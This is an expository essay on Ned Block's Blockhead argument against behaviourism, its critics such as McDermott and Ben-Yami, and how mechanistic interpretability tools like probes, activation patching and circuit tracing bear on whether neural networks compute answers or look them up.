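# Lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms in neural networks: Block's argument and the evidence from interpretability

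## Functions, algorithms and what can be seen inside a network

A system can answer questions by working out each answer or by retrieving it from a lookup table, which is a stored list of inputs paired with outputs. Both methods can produce the same answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent can still depend on how it reaches its answers, using the example of an imagined machine that converses perfectly by retrieving every reply from a list. Machines that converse now exist, and most of them are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal computations, with the aim of explaining how it produces its outputs. This research has made Block's question partly an empirical one.

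### One function, many procedures

In set theory, a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and its output. Functions with the same pairs are the same function, however their values are calculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts this with another conception, on which a function is a rule for getting from input to output. Its example is the rules "add one" and "add two, then subtract one", which define the same set of pairs but seem to be different rules, since the second takes an extra step. Anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system gets its answers needs this second conception, because a set of pairs doesn't include the method.

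The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) based a method for studying vision on the same distinction, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. At the most abstract level, the register does addition, which maps the pair (3, 4) to 7 whether people write the numbers in Arabic, binary or Roman numerals. The second level covers the notation the register uses and the algorithm, or steps, it follows. Cash registers usually add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The third level is the hardware. These levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, with nerve cells instead of wires and transistors. One notation also often allows several algorithms for the same task.

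When the number of possible inputs is finite, a big enough lookup table can realize any function that a system computes by processing information, as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*. Yetman, like many computer scientists, counts table lookup as a kind of algorithm. The debate about intelligence needs a narrower sense of the word, in which an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes outputs from inputs and applies to a whole class of cases. A multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 is not an algorithm in this sense because, as Yetman notes, it has no answer for 13 × 12.

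### Adding two-digit numbers

A full lookup table for adding two numbers from 00 to 99 needs one entry for every pair, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. To answer 47 + 38, a machine with this table only searches for the entry for that pair and returns the stored answer, 85.

The method that children learn at school gets by with a table of single-digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. That is 10 × 10 = 100 entries, plus a rule for carrying. For 47 + 38 it goes like this:

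1. Look up 7 + 8 and get 15. Write down the 5 and carry the 1.
2. Look up 4 + 3 and get 7.
3. Add the carry by looking up 7 + 1, and write the resulting 8 in front of the 5.

The two machines give the same answers to all 10,000 two-digit sums, but they differ in how they extend to longer numbers. A full table for three-digit numbers needs a million entries, and one for n-digit numbers needs 10 to the power 2n. The school method still needs only its 100 entries, because it repeats the same steps for each additional column.

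The school method and the 10,000-entry table also differ internally. Partway through the sum, the school method produces a carry, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and helps determine the tens digit of the answer. The carry is an intermediate state, meaning an internal state between input and output on which the output causally depends. The table has no state that plays this role.

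Still, the school method relies heavily on lookup. The first model of the IBM 1620, a scientific computer announced in 1959, worked this way. It had no adding circuits of the usual kind, and instead added, subtracted and multiplied by referring to tables in its main memory (IBM, 1965). The addition table took up 100 digits, but the machine could add numbers as long as its memory had room for, because the rest of the procedure worked along the columns. Users could even overwrite the table to get sums in base 8. The 1620 looked up single-digit sums such as 7 + 8 and used those results to compute longer sums such as 47 + 38, so whether it was a lookup table or an adder depends on which part of it is meant.

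It is hard to tell from the answers alone which machine produced them. A failure on 123 + 456 would suggest a table that stops at 99, but a success would still leave open a larger table. Errors do give some clues because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. But in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that inputs and outputs alone are not enough evidence about mechanism. They give the example of Michal Kosinski's tests of the language model GPT-3, which used classic stories that psychologists use to test whether children grasp that another person can hold a false belief. The model did about as well as nine-year-olds. When Tomer Ullman changed the stories slightly, in ways that still called for the same inference, performance fell sharply. The classic stories were almost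 certainly in GPT-3's training text, so its high score was weak evidence of how it had reached its answers.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, the training data, measuring how far the outputs are from the right ones, and shifting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers set aside other examples, the test data, to find out how the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A network trained on sums could reduce its error by storing the answers or by learning to carry digits, and the people who run the training don't choose between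 the two.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task is to predict the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the computation at one word can use the words before it. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, and researchers have often found it transforming information or retrieving facts.

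Neither part replaces the list of numbers at a position. Each adds something to it. If x is the list that enters a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′),

leaving aside a rescaling step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Because everything in it is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed.

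A network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its internal activity, the numbers that pass through its layers, changes with every input. A stored table would therefore have to be in the parameters, while the 1 carried in an addition would have to appear in the activity.

A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues explain that, at best, it approximates a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward part amounts to that table plus tables for triples, in which an earlier token and the current one together change the odds of the next. These are all lookup tables whose entries are probabilities. A second layer is enough to produce something beyond lookup, which is harder to describe and requires tools for looking inside the network.

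### Reading, changing and tracing

The easiest of these tools to use is the probe, a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. Researchers record its activity on a few thousand sums, label each sum "carry" or "no carry", train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe is nearly always right, the activity contains information about the carry.

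A successful probe does not show that the network carries, because the information it reads may have no effect on anything. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network that adds three numbers, in which a probe can read the sum of the first two perfectly from a state that plays no part in the output. This can happen if one unit adds the first two inputs but its outgoing connection has a weight of zero. For the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the unit holds 9. If the 9 is changed to 50, the output is still 15, because other units compute it. Millière and Buckner compare probing with throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not represent the word.

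The probe may also be computing the answer itself. If the network's activity encodes only 47 and 38, a powerful enough probe could add them and report 85. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats a similar warning, that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. Even a simple probe can mislead. If a network contained the full table, with one unit for each of the 10,000 pairs, the last digits would add up to 10 or more in 4,500 of them. A probe trained on every pair could learn which 4,500 these are and report the carry without a mistake, even though the network never computes one. Testing the probe on pairs held back from its training would expose this particular problem.

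In a more general check, the control task, researchers give the inputs random labels, train a second probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. A small difference means that the probe could have learned almost anything, but even a large one shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses *P*" among the claims that a probe for a property *P* cannot support, and they recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since probes can miss information that is present.

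A causal test requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity to see what that activity causes. The crudest kind is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and see what gets worse. Activation patching is more informative. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a model on "The capital of France is", get "Paris", and save the internal activity. They run it on "The capital of Germany is" and get "Berlin". Then they run the Germany prompt again, but replace one component's activity with its saved activity from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. To measure the effect, researchers compare the model's output with and without the patch, using a number such as its score for "Berlin" minus its score for "Paris".

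The same test would settle the case of the idle unit, since patching it changes nothing. In a large network a null result is harder to interpret, because a second pathway may supply the same information when researchers disturb the first. A swap that changes the model's answer from "Berlin" to "Paris" shows where the model represents the country, but not how it gets from the country to the capital. For capitals, a stored list of pairs is surely the sensible method. To tell a lookup table from an algorithm, researchers have to know what happens between one state and the next.

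That is the purpose of circuit tracing. A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues found the best-known small circuit in two-layer transformers. Suppose such a model is given the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens. A good guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. The model makes this prediction with two attention heads, units of attention that run in parallel within a layer. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds a trace of B. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, matches the final B against these traces, finds the match at C, and raises the odds of C. A table of which token follows which could not do the same, because the procedure depends on the match, whatever tokens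 A, B and C are. Switching off induction heads damages the model's ability to use earlier context, which is evidence that this ability depends on the circuit.

Nobody can trace the paths through a large model by hand, so programs do much of the searching. One method works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. Other tools trace features, which are patterns of internal activity that track some property of the input or the coming output. Features make better units of analysis than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. One of these tools replaces the feed-forward layers with a more readable approximation and draws a graph of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Errors in the approximation can make the graph wrong. A stricter approach starts with a simple algorithm as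 a hypothesis and tests whether its steps match the network's internal states, a relationship called causal abstraction.

Researchers test a circuit in two ways. They remove it and check that the behavior suffers, and they disrupt everything else and check that the behavior survives. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behavior, and note that components outside it may handle edge cases. A network with a well-supported circuit for carrying in addition could therefore still store the answers to some sums instead of computing them.

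## Block's argument that perfect behavior does not suffice for intelligence

The idea of a machine that converses from a lookup table is older than Block's paper. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described one in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited in 1956. They were discussing the test for machines that Alan Turing had proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Shannon and McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle pass by storing a response for every possible input and everything that came before it. Such a machine "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response", which isn't what people usually mean by thinking.

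In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland calls this the Shannon–McCarthy objection and notes that philosophers have rediscovered it several times and usually credit it to Block. Shannon and McCarthy gave it only a few sentences, whereas Block worked out which version of behaviorism the machine has to defeat and defended the result against a long list of objections. Behaviorism about intelligence is the view that having the right behavioral dispositions or capacities is enough to be intelligent. Block notes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the philosopher Stephen White arrived at the same machine independently and that Frank Jackson nicknamed it Blockhead.

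### From a test to a capacity

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He starts with a crude behaviorist definition, that a system is intelligent if and only if it passes the Turing test, and repairs it step by step. The crude definition makes the test infallible, so it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was lucky, or whether one that failed was still intelligent. A behaviorist can fix this by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass the test, which a single result may or may not reveal.

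The judge is still a weak point, because a good judge might recognize a truly intelligent machine as a machine by its style, and a mindless machine might fool a bad judge. Block's example of the second problem is ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist using a ranked list of key words. "Father" outranked "everybody", so the remark "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a stock question about the user's father. If the program found no key word, it used lines such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" This took about two hundred lines of BASIC, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. At a 1991 contest in the Boston Computer Museum, where Block was a referee, five of ten judges classified a version of ELIZA as human.

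Block therefore removes the judge, so that the definition of intelligence no longer depends on anyone's skill at asking questions. Under the new definition, a system is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make. He grants behaviorists a definition of "sensible" that doesn't already assume a mind behind the reply, though he doubts they can supply one.

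By 1981 most philosophers thought that behaviorism had failed for states such as pain and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that a desire doesn't come with a fixed set of dispositions. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if she recognizes it and doesn't mind, for example, owing a favor in return. Hilary Putnam had imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Paralyzed people can also be in pain without being able to show it, and a perfect actor could behave as if in pain without feeling any.

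When applied to a behavioral definition of intelligence, these objections prove that an intelligent being may lack the disposition to reply sensibly, because it is paralyzed or has decided that it is better off looking stupid. They don't prove that a being could have the disposition without being intelligent. A person who is not in pain can fake it perfectly, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

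Block then helps the behaviorist once more, by replacing the disposition with a capacity. To a first approximation, a disposition is a set of statements of the form

if input *i* occurs, the system emits output *o*,

while a capacity also mentions internal conditions:

if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it emits output *o*.

The state *s* might include working speech organs or a wish to cooperate. A paralyzed person and someone who plays dumb both still have the capacity to reply sensibly, so the older objections no longer apply. Block calls this definition the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. A strict behaviorist may complain that it refers to internal states. Block agrees, since he wants to show that the definition fails even with this concession.

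### The string-searching machine

The machine he sets against it handles conversations of some fixed length, say an hour. It works like this:

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A keyboard has a finite number of keys and typists have a top speed, so the number of strings is finite too.
2. A team of programmers keeps only the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. Block calls these sensible strings. After "Let's see you talk nonsense", a nonsensical reply is sensible.
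3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one of them at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine always finds a match, because the list contains a sensible continuation for anything the judge might type. Block suggests that the programmers simulate one specific person, such as his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions.

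In a second design, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write down every possible opening remark by the judge and just one reply to each. Below each reply they write every remark the judge could make next, again with one reply to each, and so on. A conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. In Block's later version, where the character is called Aunt Bubbles, the judge might open with "Explain general relativity" and get the answer "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she replies that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. The tree involves no random choices, and it merges strings that begin the same way. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, compares it to a pure strategy in game theory, a plan with a move for every position that can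 arise.

Each entry belongs to a whole conversation rather than a single remark, so the machine can seem to have a memory. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. When he asks, the machine answers correctly because the programmers wrote "Pradeep" on that branch. They wrote "Michio" on another branch, where the judge gave that name but the conversation was perhaps otherwise identical. A programmer who wanted to save space would have the machine store the name in one place and fetch it when needed. The stored name would be an intermediate state, like the carry in a sum. The pure table has only a position in the tree, with no separate state for the name.

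Block says the conversational machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and his argument also applies to machines that do more than type. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver a finite number of different signals in a given time. His example is a Martian whose eyes work like movie cameras and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. In principle, programmers could list every sequence of such signals with a suitable response to each, producing a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation.

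### Testing the premises

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. If behaviorism is true, any possible system with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever remarks it receives is intelligent.
2. Blockhead is possible.
3. Blockhead has that capacity.
4. Blockhead is not intelligent.
5. So behaviorism is false.
6. Blockhead is unintelligent because of the way it processes information.
7. So whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. This is the view that Block calls psychologism.

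It isn't clear that Turing held the view in the first premise. Copeland argues that an imaginary machine counts against Turing only if he was defining "thinking", because a definition has to hold in every possible world. Turing called his test a criterion, and in a discussion two years later he denied that he was trying to give a definition. He also allowed that a machine might think and still fail the test. If he meant only that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, a machine that could never exist there doesn't refute him. Copeland seems right, but his point defends Turing and not behaviorism. Someone who holds that intelligence is a certain capacity has to show that nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent. If that view is correct, Block argues, such a case should be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physics. He also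 asks what kind of experiment could support the behaviorist's definition if it isn't a claim about the concept of intelligence.

The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block doesn't consider its size a problem, because the second premise requires only that the description of the machine contain no contradiction.

It is less obvious whether Blockhead has quite the same capacity as a person. Its table covers only an hour, and a longer test would need a longer table. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. But people stop because they die, get bored or forget, and one can argue that the mechanisms with which they understand language have no such limit. Similarly, the school method of addition works for any number of columns, even though everyone who uses it eventually stops. Block accepts that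 people probably have an unlimited capacity in this idealized sense, and that Blockhead lacks it. He points out that describing the idealization requires separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, which a behaviorist can't do. That is a good answer to a behaviorist, but for anyone else it leaves a real difference between Blockhead and a person, which Block doesn't build on.

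One might also doubt that the capacity to reply sensibly belongs to the machine. A two-way radio gives sensible replies when a sensible person is at the other end, but the capacity is the person's. Block replies that the judge's words reach the person at the other end of the radio but never reach the table's programmers, who finished their work before the conversation began. McDermott thinks Block gives this delay too much weight. He imagines a troupe of actors who record a reply to each possible first remark and then wait to hear which one the judge makes. The judge is plainly talking to the actors. They could then prepare replies for two remarks in advance, then three, and so on until they have recorded the entire tree of possible conversations. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he does not accept any table that people wrote in this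 way as a legitimate contestant.

On Block's criterion, however, there is such a point. Actors who are only a few remarks ahead still use what the judge has said to decide which branches to extend, but once they have recorded everything, nothing the judge types affects what they do.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that Blockhead isn't intelligent, which Block supports mainly by describing the machine. McDermott concedes that nearly everyone agrees with Block, but suspects they are wrongly picturing a person of limited ability who looks up answers he doesn't understand, such as square roots in a printed table. All computers look things up at some level. The IBM 1620 looked up every single-digit sum, and it could still add long numbers. McDermott says the proper comparison is between a person and the table as a whole.

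McDermott's main argument starts with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, if such a program can exist. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a remark, works out a reply from what it knows, and updates what it knows. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often make a loop faster by "unrolling" it, which means writing out its steps several times in a row so that the machine has fewer tests to carry out. Because the conversation lasts only an hour and the judge has a finite number of possible remarks, a compiler with unlimited resources could unroll the loop completely, leaving only instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, type that." These instructions are equivalent to Blockhead's table. No step of the unrolling changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible step at which it would lose its intelligence.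 He concludes that anyone who credits the original program with a mind should credit the table with one too.

The lack of a sharp boundary isn't much of an argument by itself. Someone can remove a heap of sand one grain at a time, and no single grain's removal turns it into something else, but in the end the heap is gone. Unrolling the program also requires computation. To replace the instruction "work out a reply" with the reply itself, the compiler has to work out the replies for every conversation the judge might have, before the judge arrives. McDermott describes the transformations as "perfectly mindless", but if running the model amounts to thinking, then running it through every possible conversation involves thinking too. This process is more like the troupe of actors that he had ruled out. The resulting table looks like a record of thinking rather than another instance of it.

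McDermott does refute a careless version of the fourth premise, which says that a system can't be intelligent if it works by looking things up. Block needs the stronger description of the machine, that it does nothing but look things up.

### Borrowed answers and elementary processing

Blockhead could be unintelligent for some reason other than its processing, so the sixth premise needs separate support. Block himself seems at first to give another reason when he writes that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. He denies that this is true of every programmed machine, because designers might equip one with general principles of learning and problem solving. The intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents had a large part in producing it. McDermott agrees, and mentions game-playing programs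 that find forced wins too deep for their programmers to have seen. If Blockhead makes a clever pun, however, someone on the programming team has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

Another objection is that Block gives the word "intelligence" a new meaning. People normally judge intelligence by what someone can do, and Block adds a condition about what goes on inside. He replies with a chess story that the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the second grandmaster to answer, and copies the answer back to the first board. His play is brilliant in both games, and he got the method from a comic book. People who learn this stop treating the games as evidence of genius. They don't have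 to redefine intelligence to do so, because the ordinary concept already allows that a performance can mislead.

Both replies are about borrowed answers, but Block's objection also applies to a table that nobody wrote. In his sixteenth footnote, he supposes that a cosmic accident produced the same table without any programmers. Nobody thought of the puns in it, so the machine isn't repeating anyone's answers. Block holds that it would be just as unintelligent as before, because "its information processing is of the most elementary sort". The quality of the answers, whether it comes from the programmers' intelligence or from luck, hides how simple the processing is.

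McDermott's complaint about the actors doesn't apply to the accidental table, which can't be relaying anybody's mind. McDermott allows that a table could have come into being with the Big Bang, though he remarks that nearly all such tables would print gibberish. But the footnote also limits how much the chess story can prove, because Jones takes his moves from two grandmasters, while the accidental table takes its replies from no one. Anyone who concludes that this table is unintelligent has to believe that finding a match in a list and printing the next entry is too simple a process to count as thought, whatever the list contains and wherever it came from. By the same reasoning, learning from human writing doesn't by itself make a language model's answers mere echoes. That would depend on what the model does with what it learned.

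### Martians and humans

Block thinks that philosophers reject psychologism partly because they fear it is chauvinistic. If processing matters, a machine might have to process information as people do to be intelligent. He asks readers to imagine that humans meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their movies, and that psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species have very different mental mechanisms.

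He compares the difference to a choice between engineering designs. One designer of a reasoning machine might have it store information as English sentences and give it rules for drawing inferences from English. Another might have it translate the sentences into an artificial language with a clearer logical form, which simplifies the rules but adds the work of translation. If humans and Martians differ in ways like this, it would be absurd to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. Psychologism implies only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behavior, which is compatible with many other kinds being able to.

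It would be more awkward for Block if humans themselves turned out to work like Blockhead. He says he isn't sure what he would say then. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would exist in that case, and still be an atheist. Similarly, if "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans do, Block would have to admit that string-searchers are intelligent if humans turned out to search strings, but he can still deny that humans work that way.

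In a footnote to this passage, Block suggests that a word like "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing humans have only if that processing meets some minimal description. Tigers, for example, could conceivably turn out to be automata, but not ideas. He would argue that string-searchers fall below the minimum for intelligence, so if humans were string-searchers, nobody would ever have been intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with his answer in the main text, but the argument against behaviorism doesn't depend on either answer as long as humans are not in fact string-searchers.

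Block thinks it would be facetious to suggest that his reader answers arguments by looking up stored replies. Someone would have had to record both his arguments and a response to them long ago, and put both recordings into the reader's brain. He adds that experiments in cognitive psychology, though crude, are overwhelming evidence against the idea. The appeal to common sense doesn't carry over to language models, because people did write down an enormous number of remarks and replies before training began, and it takes research to find out how much of this a model stores.

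### Ben-Yami's reply

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Blockhead isn't intelligent but denies that its processing has anything to do with why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) argues that the machine's linguistic behavior is deficient, so the example supports a version of behaviorism. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he says that people know the machine lacks intelligence because it can only reproduce answers that others gave it in advance. If they had given it unintelligent answers, it would have answered unintelligently. The judge in a Turing test is fooled only because they don't know this fact about what the machine can do with language, and nobody needs to know anything about its mechanism to conclude that it isn't intelligent.

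Ben-Yami is right that the relevant fact about Blockhead is very general and doesn't depend on whether the table is on tape or on a chip, or whether the machine searches strings or a tree. But "it can only reproduce stored answers" is still a statement about where the answers come from. Suppose you had complete records of what the machine would say in every possible hour of conversation, and of what an Aunt Bertha who gives exactly the same answers would say. The records would be identical, so you couldn't tell from them which speaker was reproducing stored answers. The point about unintelligent answers has the same weakness. It describes what would happen if someone changed the machine's contents, and a change to Aunt Bertha's brain could also make her answer stupidly.

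Ben-Yami's position is broader than the behaviorism that Block attacks. In the interview, he rejects defining mental states in terms of behavior and proposes that the criteria for what someone thinks or wants include more than behavior, but are public or can become public. On this view, it might matter that people could watch the programmers fill the table. But the table in Block's footnote arose by accident, so there were no programmers to watch. One could discover that the machine only reproduces stored answers by opening it up, or perhaps by noticing that it stops responding after the hour is over. If opening it up counts as a public criterion, then Ben-Yami's view allows internal processing to determine whether the machine is intelligent, as psychologism requires. If it doesn't count, he has to rely on the machine's falling silent, which doesn't distinguish it from people, since they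 also eventually fall silent.

### The missing account of richness

A critic who accepts all this can still ask what is special about the processing that humans and Martians do. Perhaps Blockhead lacks intelligence while humans lack "shmintelligence", the corresponding property of machines like Blockhead, and there is no reason to prefer one to the other. Block answers that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and that he isn't objecting merely because its processing differs from ours. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he wishes he could say more. But he doesn't think the argument needs a fuller account, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied that paper clips are alive without having a better definition to offer.

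This is a fair defense of the argument against behaviorism, but it leaves the positive half of psychologism with very little content, and the last pages of the paper make it harder to add more. Block imagines a computer that predicts everything a person would type by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in the person's body. Other versions simulate the person's neurons, or apply a finished psychological theory to a description of the person's mental mechanisms. He believes these machines are arguably unintelligent too, though he says he lacks the space to make the case properly. They aren't lookup tables, and their processing is far from elementary. If he is right, then richness can't simply be the amount of computation that goes into a reply, and the unintelligent machines that could pass a Turing test may have no interesting kind of processing in common.

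In another footnote, Block gives a reason for denying intelligence to some of these simulators: the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among human mental states. This is more definite than "richness", but he doesn't say how close the match has to be. Requiring a very close match would exclude the Martians, while allowing a loose one might admit some of the machines he wants to keep out. His counterexample works because Blockhead has a stored reply for every conversation and no other resources. It doesn't settle whether a system that looks up some of its answers and computes the rest is intelligent.

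## How large the table would be, and what its size shows

Blockhead needs a stored reply for every conversation that a judge could have with it in an hour. Block makes a rough count of these conversations, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's talk takes 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

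(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

or a 1 followed by 1,500 zeros, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

The tree version of the machine is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. Only the judge's fifty sentences add branches, so on the same assumptions the tree has (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches. McDermott counts everything a judge could type, including nonsense, because the machine needs a reply to that too. With 95 characters and a limit of 500 characters per remark, there are 95^500, or about 10^989, possible remarks, nearly all of them gibberish. If the judge has to use mostly words from a list of the 10,000 most common, more than 10^367 remarks are left. McDermott estimates that the whole tree, with roughly fifty exchanges per interview, has about 10^17,500 nodes, though exactly fifty would give about 10^18,400. The table would also have to store how long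 to wait before each reply, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

Block and McDermott arrive at figures that differ by thousands of zeros because they make different assumptions about what the judge can say. Under either set of assumptions, each extra exchange multiplies the size of the tree by the number of remarks the judge could make.

### A table for a language model

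A language model allows a more exact count. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of V tokens and a context of n tokens, meaning that it can take in at most n tokens at once. There are V choices for each token, so there are V × V texts of two tokens and V^n texts of full length. A table of the model's outputs needs a row for each full-length text. It also needs rows for shorter texts, but in the example below these add less than one row in 50,000.

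Pythia 12B, a model that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific work, has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens. Its table would therefore have 50,688^2,048 rows, or about 10^9,636, one for each possible sequence of 2,048 tokens. Each row has to hold a score for every possible next token. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, Julian D'Costa calculates that the table would take up 1.8 × 10^9,641 bytes, or eight bytes per score. He adds that datacenters covering every planet in the galaxy would still fall short by a factor of about 10^9,599.

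The Hugging Face page *pythia 12b* lists about 11.3 billion parameters for the network, which take up about 45 gigabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the context would square the number of rows in the table but hardly change the number of parameters, because the network applies the same ones at every position in the text. The school method of addition similarly uses the same 100 single-digit sums for every column.

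Pythia therefore can't contain a full table of its own inputs and outputs. This alone doesn't show that its processing is sophisticated. A network with the same design but random parameters would produce gibberish, yet it would be just as compact and its table would have just as many rows. Compactness is therefore informative only if the system also performs well.

### Conceivable tables and real machines

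Block's argument against behaviorism requires only that the table be conceivable, whatever its size, but he thought the machine might be physically possible too. He argued that, as far as physicists knew, matter in some part of the universe could be infinitely divisible. The machine's tapes might then fit into a space the size of a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that physics rules this out. According to the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information the region can hold, however finely its matter divides.

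Block also considers the objection that the link between sensible conversation and intelligence is a law of human psychology rather than a definition. He replies that the table would at most break laws of physics. In a world with different physics, people with our psychology could live alongside the table, so the supposed law would be false there. His reply seems right, and Shieber accepts Block's main point that the machine is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

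Someone who has had a long conversation with an actual machine is asking a different question: what is the machine probably doing inside? Physical limits matter to that question, because a table too large to exist could not have produced the conversation.

Similar limits matter to the claim that computers could never converse like people. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so a program that converses like a person exists mathematically. Aaronson argues that critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose can deny that a real computer could do it only by claiming that any such program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does. Aaronson saw no compelling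 evidence for this in 2011. Language models that hold long conversations with a few gigabytes of parameters are now strong evidence against it.

### A few seconds of conversation

Shieber uses an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, to work out what a Turing test can reveal about real machines. In an interactive proof, a verifier keeps questioning a prover until a false claim would almost certainly have failed. Suppose the prover claims that two large diagrams of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks which diagram it came from. If the structures are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right *k* times in a row is 1 in 2^*k*.

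Shieber treats the Turing test as an analogous proof that a machine has a general capacity to reply sensibly. The judge picks *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine does well in more than 75 percent of them. If the machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of its doing this well would be less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The calculation holds only if the machine's makers couldn't foresee which conversations the judge would pick. Success on topics the makers had prepared for wouldn't prove that the machine has the general capacity.

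A machine could pass a test with little memory if it happened to store replies to just the questions that come up, but the sampling argument shows that such luck is extremely unlikely. A table that covers half of all possible conversations needs half as much storage as the full one, which is still far too much. A table with *S* bits lasts for roughly log₂ *S* bits of conversation, so halving the table shortens the conversation by one bit, or about a fifth of a word of written English.

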